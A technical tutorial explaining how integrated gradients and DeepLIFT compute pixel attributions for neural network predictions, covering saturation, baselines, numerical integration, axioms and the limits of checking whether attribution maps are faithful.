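# Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT: computing pixel attributions and testing how far they can be trusted

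## What a pixel attribution is and why the gradient alone is not enough

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a trained neural network. Each gives every feature of the input a number, its share of the network's output. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and the numbers can be displayed as an image showing which parts raised or lowered the score. Integrated gradients comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan of Google. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje of Stanford University. Neither method is specific to images. The Google group also ran integrated gradients on text and molecules, and the Stanford group ran DeepLIFT on DNA sequences.

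### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a list of scores, one for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. A grey-scale image has one brightness value per pixel and a colour image has three (red, green and blue), so a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) studies a network that learned from 1.2 million photographs to score 1,000 classes.

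The raw scores are called logits. The last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The probability of "dog" can therefore rise because the logit for "dog" rises or because the logit for "cat" falls. Simonyan and colleagues worked with the logit for this reason, and Shrikumar and colleagues also prefer it. Sundararajan and colleagues instead define their method for an output between 0 and 1, which fits a probability. A map of the logit and a map of the probability explain different functions, so anyone who publishes a map should state which one it explains.

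An attribution is the number that a method gives to one pixel as its share of the output for a chosen class. The attributions for one image together form an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which is meant to show which pixels produced the score. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display, in which red marks pixels that raise the score and blue marks pixels that lower it. A colour image has three attributions per pixel, one for each colour channel, and the person drawing the map has to reduce them to one, for instance by adding them up.

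Saying that a pixel produced part of an output requires a point of comparison. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it with what would have happened without that cause. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore define an attribution relative to a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there". For an object classifier, they suggest a black image. DeepLIFT calls the baseline the reference.

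### The gradient as an explanation

The attribution map that takes the least computation uses the gradient and no explicit baseline. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes by a very small amount and the others stay fixed.

Simonyan and colleagues motivate using the gradient with a linear model, in which the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Each x is a pixel value, each w is a fixed weight, and b is a constant called the bias. The size of a weight shows how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that approximation are the gradients at that image. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes them all in one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues then took the absolute value of each gradient and kept the largest of the three colour values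 at each pixel.

Their gradient maps contained information about where objects were. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where the task was to draw boxes around objects, they derived the boxes from these maps and reached a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winning entry had 29.9%, but Simonyan's network was trained only on class labels, without any boxes. The maps are hard to read, however. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes raw gradient maps as visually noisy and only roughly matched, at best, to the regions a person would pick out. The gradient map is still the standard starting point. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines a saliency map this way and describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at".

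The gradient alone does not measure how much each input contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow over ten years into a capital of C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more to the final capital if it went into the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, multiplying each gradient by the amount invested shows that the first contributed more, 105,000 dollars against 10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second product, but its total of 115,000 requires 10,000.) Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution because it describes the effect of a tiny change, and the products a global one because they describe what each investment contributed compared with its absence.

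The products in the example, each pixel's value times its gradient, are themselves an attribution method called gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this method has a hidden baseline of all zeros, because a pixel's value is its distance from zero. The method is exact for a linear model, where the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at zero. It can fail badly for a deep network, and both 2017 papers start from this failure.

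### Saturation

Most of the trouble comes from the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its gradient is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Image networks contain many of these units, and during the backward pass no gradient passes through any unit whose input was negative.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 0 the ReLU's input is 1, so the network's output is 0. The output rises with x until it reaches 1 at x = 1. Beyond that point the ReLU's input is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the network's output stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, even though changing x, the only input, from 0 to 2 raises the network's output from 0 to 1. This is called saturation, which means that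 the feature has already had its full effect and small changes to it no longer affect the output.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* turns the example into a requirement called Sensitivity(a). If an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Both the gradient and gradient times input violate this requirement.

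With two inputs, the problem also affects a method that uses no gradients, which is to cover up one feature at a time and watch the score. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a network whose output rises with i₁ + i₂ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. At i₁ = i₂ = 1, setting either input to zero leaves the output unchanged, because the other input is enough to keep it at its maximum. A person using this method would conclude that neither input matters. The same thing could happen with a photograph of a dog if either ear were sufficient evidence for the classifier.

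Saturation also occurs in smooth functions, without the sharp corner of a ReLU. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises from 0 to about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034. Gradient times input would therefore credit the feature with about 3.4% of the change in output it caused.

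Toy functions show only that the failure is possible. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan looked for it in Inception, a large image classifier. They gradually scaled all pixel intensities in photographs from zero to their true values and tracked the score Inception gave its top class. Some flattening is unavoidable in a probability, which cannot rise above 1, but they were surprised to find that the logits and the outputs of intermediate layers flattened too. They hypothesized that training causes this, because once a network has learned a feature well, a typical image lies far from the decision boundary, where small changes no longer matter. If so, the gradient would be least informative about the features the network has learned best.

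How often saturation spoils a map seems to depend on the task. Shrikumar and colleagues used several methods to rank the pixels of handwritten digits from MNIST, erased the top-ranked ones, and measured how far the network's scores shifted from the original digit towards another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which they take as a sign that the gradient's failures are uncommon on MNIST. But they tested a small network on small, clean images, so the Inception result is the better guide for photographs.

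### Thresholding

The opposite error, giving an input too much credit instead of none, occurs where a unit switches on. Shrikumar and colleagues use the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10, f(x) = ReLU(x − 10). Up to x = 10, both the output and the gradient are 0. Just above 10, the output is still close to 0, but the gradient is 1, so gradient times input jumps from 0 to slightly over 10. For the attributions to add up to the output, the bias would have to receive −10, but it is not part of the image and does not appear on any map.

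The table shows both toy functions at a few points. The last column gives the change in output from x = 0. With a single input and a zero baseline, the attribution should equal this change.

| Function | x | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input | Output minus output at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 10) | 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
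| ReLU(x − 10) | 10.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10.01 | 0.01 |
| ReLU(x − 10) | 12 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 2 |

When x increases from 9.99 to 10.01, the output changes by only 0.01, but the attribution changes by about 10. The explanation can therefore change sharply even when the input and output barely change.

Shrikumar and colleagues also saw this effect in a network trained to detect short patterns in simulated DNA. A good method should give a stretch of DNA more credit the better it matches the pattern. With gradient times input, credit instead jumped at a certain match strength and varied little above it, so weak matches could receive far too much credit. Credit rose more gradually with methods that compare the input with a reference.

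### Comparing with a baseline

Both 2017 methods repair the two failures by replacing the slope at one point with a comparison to a baseline. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line of images from the baseline to the actual image, then multiplies each pixel's average by how much that pixel changed. DeepLIFT runs the network on the baseline and on the image, computes how much each neuron's activation differs between the two, and passes the difference in the output back through the layers to the pixels. With a baseline of zero, both methods give exactly the last column of the table for the toy functions.

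Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both aim at completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the output at the image minus the output at the baseline. (DeepLIFT's term for this is summation-to-delta.) Completeness determines the attribution when there is only one input, so the two methods have to agree. With 30,000 inputs it fixes only the total, and the methods can divide that total among the pixels differently. The division also depends on the choice of baseline.

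The gradient is the right tool for finding out how to change an image so that its score moves, but it is a poor explanation of the score the image already has. Ancona and colleagues mention one use for it, the construction of adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier.

### Three questions about reliability

Anyone who relies on an attribution map needs to know whether it was computed correctly, whether it is stable under small changes to the image, and whether it is faithful to the model. Confirming one of these is very little evidence for the others.

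Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. Checking this is worthwhile because a large gap means that something went wrong in the computation. But the check is easy to pass, even for a method that assigns the entire difference to the top left pixel, so passing it doesn't show that the attributions are on the right pixels.

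An attribution method is steady if its map changes little when the image changes by an amount that should not matter. Sarpong and Commey describe one measure, max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the map that any alteration of the image within a given radius can cause. A milder test adds random noise to the image and checks how well the old and new rankings of the features agree. The two can give very different results for the same method, because random noise is unlikely to produce the worst alteration, while a deliberate search may find it.

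A steady map can still mislead. In the saturated function above, the gradient is exactly 0 at x = 2 and at every nearby input, so it is steady but misses the feature's entire effect. Researchers therefore measure steadiness and faithfulness separately. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026), a study of networks that predict an engine's remaining working life from its sensor readings, tests steadiness by adding slight noise to the readings and comparing the rankings. It tests faithfulness by setting the highest-ranked readings to zero, up to 40% of them, and recording how quickly the prediction changes.

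Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to define. An explanation is usually called faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning, a definition that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces to Jacovi and Goldberg. The paper finds this too informal to check and proposes two conditions instead. The attributions must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the input, and the interventions must produce inputs of a kind the model was trained on. The second condition addresses an old worry about tests that delete pixels. The score may drop only because an image full of blanked-out pixels looks unlike anything in the training data.

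Looking at the map doesn't show whether the attribution is right either. In one photograph from Sundararajan and colleagues, whose class is cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients highlights pixels of the leaf as well as the insect. The method may have put credit in the wrong place, or the network may really use leaves as evidence for butterflies, in which case a map confined to the insect would be wrong. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour maps that match their expectations and may mark down maps that follow the network more closely. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of altering the images from errors by the model and errors by the method. They therefore turned to axioms such as Sensitivity(a), which constrain the method before anyone looks at a picture. But these axioms apply only to the method, so they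 can't establish whether this particular network relies on the leaf.

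## Computing integrated gradients

Integrated gradients works on any network whose gradients a program can compute, and it leaves the network unchanged. To explain the score of one class for one image, the user takes these steps:

1. Choose the output F to explain, which is either the logit or the probability of the class.
2. Choose the baseline x′. For photographs, this is often a black image.
3. Create m images that lead from the baseline to the photograph x in equal steps. The k-th of them is x′ + (k/m)(x − x′). With a black baseline, these are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness.
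4. Run the network on all m images, compute the gradient of F for every pixel value by backpropagation, and average the m gradients.
5. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the amount by which that pixel value differs from the baseline.
6. Add up all the products and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If they are too far apart, repeat with a larger m.
7. Reduce the three colour values at each pixel to one and draw the map.

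A map with 50 steps takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map, although software can process many of the blended images at once.

### The formula and why the attributions add up

Averaging over m images approximates an integral. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the position on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the image (α = 1), and ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient for feature i. A computer replaces the integral with a Riemann sum, which takes the gradient at m points and gives each a weight of 1/m:

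IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α. Moving along the line changes all features at once, each at its own constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. Integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). The attributions therefore add up to the change in output.

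This proof has a gap for networks with ReLUs, because they have corners where no gradient exists. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it was enough for F to be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point to a counterexample, Cantor's staircase. This function is continuous and has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but it climbs from 0 to 1, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under two stronger conditions. The change in the output must never exceed some fixed multiple of the change in the input, which holds for common networks, and the gradient must exist at almost every point on the line itself.

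The condition on the line can fail. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Because x₁ and x₂ are equal all along the line, the gradient exists nowhere on it and integrated gradients is undefined. Software will still return numbers. If a program computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and sets the gradient of ReLU at zero to 0, x₂ gets the entire attribution. Swapping x₁ and x₂ in that expression gives it all to x₁ instead. The attributions add up to the correct total in both cases, so the completeness check does not reveal the problem.

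### Logit or probability

Shrikumar and colleagues use a small example to argue for explaining the logit rather than the probability. A sigmoid turns a single logit y into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−y)). Let y = x₁ + x₂, and let the baseline be zero for both inputs, which gives a probability of 0.5. If x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability is almost 1, and x₁ gets the whole increase of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability is again almost 1, and each input gets 0.25. (The paper prints "very close to 0" for this output, which must be a misprint for 1.) So x₁ has doubled while its attribution has halved. Explaining the logit gives x₁ an attribution of 50 in the first case and 100 in the second. The example was written for DeepLIFT, but integrated gradients gives the same numbers. The effect matters most when comparing attributions across images, since the shares within each image are the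 same for the logit and the probability.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue for computing attributions from the probability rather than the logit. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same quantity t to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But if t varies with the image, it changes the gradient of every logit. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities for every image but have very different attribution maps for their logits.

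*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer to draw a coarse heatmap. The experimenters added a term to every logit that depended on units in one corner of the network's final pooling layer. This strongly distorted the heatmaps for the logits but did not change those for the probabilities. Since the alteration was deliberate, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such a term.

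To avoid this problem while still using the logit, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting each feature's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to the class being explained. For integrated gradients, this amounts to explaining the class's logit minus the mean of all the logits, which cancels the shared term t and takes no extra runs.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the Grad-CAM map for a class's softmax probability, before Grad-CAM removes negative values, is a weighted sum of differences between that class's logit map and the logit maps of the other classes. A region that raises all the logits equally therefore gets a value of zero. The probability map suits a user who wants to know why the network preferred this class to the others, and the logit map suits one who wants to know what raised this class's own score.

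*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods that integrate gradients did better when they explained logits. It tested them on networks with a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a chosen class, so that the experimenters knew which pixels should get credit. The logit also needs fewer integration steps.

### How many steps to take

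The saturating toy function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is useful because its exact attribution is known. For an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 up to x = 1 and 0 beyond it, so the average gradient along the path is ½ and the attribution is 2 · ½ = 1. With five steps, the Riemann sum uses the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the estimated attribution is 2 · ⅖ = 0.8.

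The table shows how the result changes with the number of steps and with where in each step the program evaluates the gradient. The program treats the gradient exactly at the corner as 0, as software usually does.

| Point in each step | Steps | Points where the gradient is 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Right end | 20 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Right end | 100 | 49 | 0.98 |
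| Middle | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Middle | 21 | 10 | 0.95 |

The midpoint rule is exact with 20 steps only because the corner falls between two steps. With 21 steps, a midpoint lands on the corner and the result is less accurate.

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error from using the gradient at the left end of each step. The bound is half the sum, over all steps, of the absolute rate of change of the gradient times the square of the step's length. With equal steps, doubling their number therefore roughly halves the bound. Most of the error comes from stretches where the gradient changes quickly, so the paper's method places its points to minimize the bound.

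Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum to within 5% of the change in output. They advise developers to check the sum and use more steps if it is off. For the toy function, the sum with 20 right-end steps is off by 10% and fails this check, while 40 steps would bring the sum to 0.95.

The number of steps needed depends heavily on the network. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues got comparable results with 5 and 10 midpoint intervals. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system, which they attributed to the network being highly nonlinear. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 points for 123 of its 128 comparisons with a reference and 2,048 for the other five.

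The number of steps needed also depends on whether the output is the probability or the logit. In the sigmoid example with both inputs at 100, nearly all of the probability's rise occurs in the first 3% of the line. With 20 right-end steps, the first point is 5% of the way along, so each input gets about 0.0002 instead of 0.25. Even 300 steps give only about 0.21. The logit in this example is linear, so one step gives the exact answer. Real logits are not linear, but they don't have the extra saturation that the sigmoid adds.

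The completeness check would catch the sigmoid failure, because the attributions would add up to about 0.0005 instead of 0.5. But it tests only the total, so errors in individual pixels can cancel out. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), on graph neural networks, proves that the gap between the attributions' sum and the correct total equals the numerical error in the integral of the features' summed contributions.

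Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how far off individual attributions can be. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the line from baseline to image splits into segments with constant gradients. Their program finds the ends of these segments and computes one gradient for each. It then multiplies each feature's gradient by the change in that feature over the segment and adds up the results. The toy function has two segments of length 1, with gradients of 1 and 0, so its attribution is exactly 1.

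They applied this to three networks trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, with a black baseline. They also computed the usual approximation, with enough steps for the attributions to add up to roughly the right total, but its mean relative error was still 25–45%. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, was more accurate with fewer points.

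A more recent result is reassuring about the ranking of contributions. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses the same kind of integral to assign credit to routes through a network instead of pixels. On 1,012 images labelled 3, the completeness error was below 1% even at the smallest number of steps. But it took 64 steps for the top-ranked routes on the vast majority of images to overlap by more than 0.9 with those found at 512 steps. This is consistent with Sotoudeh and Thakur, because a ranking can settle while the values are still inaccurate. It also suggests supplementing the sum check by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the map changes.

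### Turning the numbers into a picture

Drawing the map still requires choosing how to combine the colour channels, whether to keep the signs, and what range of values to display. Suppose a pixel has attributions of +0.3 for red, −0.2 for green and 0 for blue. Adding them gives 0.1, while adding their absolute values gives 0.5, so the pixel could look faint on one map and bright on another. Sundararajan and colleagues add the signed values, which keeps the total for the image correct.

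Taking absolute values removes the distinction between pixels that raised the score and pixels that lowered it. This is harmless if you only want to know where the network is sensitive, but it makes evidence against a class look like evidence for it. In the backdoor benchmark, plain gradient methods consistently did better with absolute values, and methods that integrate gradients depended on them less. The benchmark therefore uses signed values for integrated gradients, which also preserves completeness.

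Clipping sets every value above some limit to that limit, usually because a few extreme pixels would otherwise leave the rest of the map dark. If one pixel has an attribution of 1 and the pixels of an object have 0.01 each, a linear scale with 255 levels of brightness puts the object at level 2 or 3, which is nearly invisible. With a limit of 0.02, the object appears at about half brightness, but the extreme pixel looks only twice as important as the others, although its attribution is 100 times as large. A low limit can therefore make attribution seem spread across a whole object when most of it is in a handful of pixels.

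For photographs of objects, Sundararajan and colleagues multiplied each photograph by its attributions to show the parts that received credit. The result looks natural, but some of its detail comes from the photograph, and dark pixels stay dark whatever their attribution. For medical images, they laid the attributions over a grey version of the image, with positive values in green and negative values in red, which makes the signs visible and keeps the attributions distinct from the image.

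### Path methods and the axioms

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the image. A path γ(α) could brighten some pixels early and others late. The attribution of feature i along such a path is

∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂γᵢ · γᵢ′(α) dα

where γᵢ′(α) is the speed at which the path changes that feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. They all satisfy completeness, for the same reason as before, but they divide the total differently.

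Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with F = x₁x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). If x₁ is on the horizontal axis, its attribution is the area under the path, and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it. The straight line gives x₁ and x₂ ½ each. A path that raises x₁ to 1 before changing x₂ gives everything to x₂, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero.

Researchers have since designed other paths for images. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes the pixels with small gradients first. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several more, including one that starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it, and others that use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. A curved path can add its own numerical error. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) has to estimate the speed of its path from small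 differences, and reports the completeness gap for each sample.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line with axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have:

- Sensitivity (a) is the requirement that the plain gradient violates under saturation. Sensitivity (b) demands an attribution of zero for a feature on which the output does not depend at all.
- Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their layers differ. Integrated gradients has this property because it uses only gradients of the whole function. DeepLIFT does not.
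- Linearity means that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry applies to two features that can always swap values without changing the output. If they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues in two stages that integrated gradients is unique. It first states that path methods are the only ones that always satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, relying on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about cost sharing, the branch of economics that studies how participants should split the cost of a joint project. It then argues that, among path methods, only the one that follows a straight line preserves symmetry.

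Sundararajan and colleagues make an exception for methods that average over several paths. The best known is the Shapley value, which is computed by switching features from baseline to image one at a time and averaging over every possible order. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, the smaller input, while the Shapley value assigns ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two is somewhat subjective.

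Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example that favours integrated gradients. For the function x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, with a baseline of zero, the Shapley value again splits the output equally between x₁ and x₂, whereas integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the second split more equitable because x₁ appears 100 times in the product.

### The dispute over uniqueness

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) object in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that Friedman's theorem does not cover neural networks. The theorem assumes a smooth cost function that is zero when nobody demands anything and never falls when someone demands more, and it requires every participant's share to be zero or positive. A network's output has corners, need not be zero at the baseline and can fall as a pixel gets brighter, and its attributions can be negative.

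The mismatch makes the claim false as stated. Friedman considered only paths on which each feature moves in one direction from its baseline value to its final value. Paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms, but can give results that no average of one-directional paths can.

For x₁x₂, the path could also run along the edges of the unit square from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) again to (1, 1). On this path, x₂ rises twice while x₁ is 1, so its attribution is 2, and x₁ falls once while x₂ is 1, so its attribution is −1. The attributions add up to 1, as they should, but x₁ gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the output in the square.

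To rule out such paths, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their values in the image. They prove that, for smooth functions, the methods satisfying this axiom, completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages of one-directional path methods. They extend the result to networks with ReLUs and maximum operations, provided the attribution exists and the paths do not run along corners.

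This repairs the first stage of the argument, but the symmetry stage also has a problem. Lerma and Lucas constructed a method whose path is straight when the two features start equal and end equal, and generally curved otherwise. The symmetry axiom applies only when the path is straight, so the method satisfies the axiom even though it is not integrated gradients. They call their example artificial and see no reason to use it in practice.

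*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) argues that a path fitted to one function may preserve symmetry for that function, even if only the straight line preserves it for every function.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by adding affine scale invariance, which requires attributions not to depend on the units of the input. For example, converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius should not change its attribution if the model and the baseline are converted too. Integrated gradients is the only one-directional path method that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. The axiom suits images because programs often rescale pixel values before passing them to a network.

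The dispute doesn't undermine integrated gradients itself, which satisfies all of these axioms wherever it is defined. But accepting the original axioms no longer commits anyone to using the method, and the extra axioms are open to debate. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

### The diabetic retinopathy example

In the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye complication of diabetes, from photographs of the retina. They computed attributions for one photograph using a black baseline. The attributions were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions and matched the lesions a person could see. Pixels around the edge of a lesion had positive attributions and those inside it had negative ones. The researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary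 of the lesion.

The example shows that the method can pick out small structures in a large image, which is useful for a disease with small lesions. The conclusion about boundaries is less certain. With a black baseline, a negative attribution means that brightening the pixel from black lowered the score on average. If the lesions are dark, as haemorrhages are, a network that looks for dark spots on a brighter background would produce the same pattern. A map of absolute values would have hidden this pattern. Altering the edge and the interior separately could help decide between the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

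*Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review, describes a later study in which ophthalmologists graded retinal images with the help of a network's predictions and its integrated gradients heatmaps. They were more accurate than they were without assistance, and more accurate than the network alone, but their accuracy fell for patients without the disease. Grading took longer at first but sped up with experience.

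The screening system in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* shows heatmaps only when the network predicts disease, because its developers were concerned about grading time. It computes the integral with 20 points, groups the highlighted pixels into clusters, and shows the doctor a circle around each cluster, but not the signs or sizes of the attributions.

A study of doctors' accuracy measures whether the maps are useful, not whether they reflect the network's computation. Overlap with lesions is also weak evidence that they reflect it. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* counted how often the maps touched structures that experts had marked. Among 415 images of disease grade 2, the integrated gradients maps touched hard exudates, a type of lesion, in 228 of the 238 images that the network graded correctly and 156 of the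 177 that it graded incorrectly. They also touched the optic disc, which is part of every healthy eye, in 234 of the correctly graded images and all 177 of the others.

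## Computing DeepLIFT scores

DeepLIFT needs no series of blended images, only one run on the baseline, one on the photograph and one sweep back through the network. (A neuron is a single unit of the network. It computes one number, its activation, from the activations that feed into it.) The steps are:

1. Choose the output to explain, usually the logit, and the baseline.
2. Run the network on the baseline and store the activation of every neuron.
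3. Run the network on the image and subtract the stored values, which gives each neuron's difference from the baseline.
4. Starting at the output, work back layer by layer and compute how much of the output's difference each neuron accounts for per unit of its own difference.
5. Multiply the resulting number for each pixel by that pixel's difference from the baseline. The products are the attributions.
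6. Add up the attributions and compare the total with the change in output.

### Multipliers and their chain rule

Shrikumar and colleagues write Δx for the difference between a neuron's activation on the image and on the baseline. The contribution C(x, t) is the part of Δt, the difference at a target neuron t, that the method attributes to Δx. If a set of neurons fully determines t, their contributions must add up to Δt. The multiplier is the contribution per unit of difference:

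m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

It resembles a gradient, but it covers the whole step from baseline to image.

Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as gradients. If the inputs xᵢ feed the hidden neurons yⱼ, and these feed the output z, then

m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z)

This definition preserves completeness. If we multiply both sides by Δxᵢ and sum over all i, the left side becomes the sum of the attributions. On the right side, the terms m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · Δxᵢ add up to Δyⱼ for each hidden neuron, and the products m(yⱼ, z) · Δyⱼ then add up to Δz. A program therefore needs only a rule for each kind of layer and a backward pass to combine the multipliers.

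### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule applies to fully connected and convolutional layers, before the nonlinearity. If y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, then Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ, so input i contributes wᵢΔxᵢ and its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. The bias b is the same for the actual and reference inputs, so it cancels out of Δy and DeepLIFT assigns it no contribution.

The Rescale rule covers nonlinearities with a single input, such as the ReLU or the sigmoid. With only one input, completeness leaves no choice, and the multiplier is

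m(x, y) = Δy / Δx

When Δx is close to zero, this division becomes numerically unstable, so the program uses the ordinary gradient instead.

These two rules are enough to compute attributions for the saturated network with two inputs, 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂). Moving from a baseline of zero to i₁ = i₂ = 1 lowers the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = ½. Each input enters the ReLU with a weight of −1, and the ReLU enters the output with a weight of −1, so each input's multiplier is (−1) · ½ · (−1) = ½. Each input changes by 1, so its attribution is also ½, whereas the gradient gives zero.

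### The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule uses only the net change in a neuron's input. If one feature raises that input and another lowers it by as much or more, a ReLU's output may not change, and neither feature receives any attribution through that neuron. RevealCancel handles the positive and negative changes separately.

For this purpose, the Linear rule splits Δx, the change in the input to a nonlinearity, into Δx⁺, the sum of all the positive terms wᵢΔxᵢ, and Δx⁻, the sum of all the negative ones. RevealCancel then asks how much the nonlinearity f changes when each part arrives first and when it arrives second, and averages the two cases:

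Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

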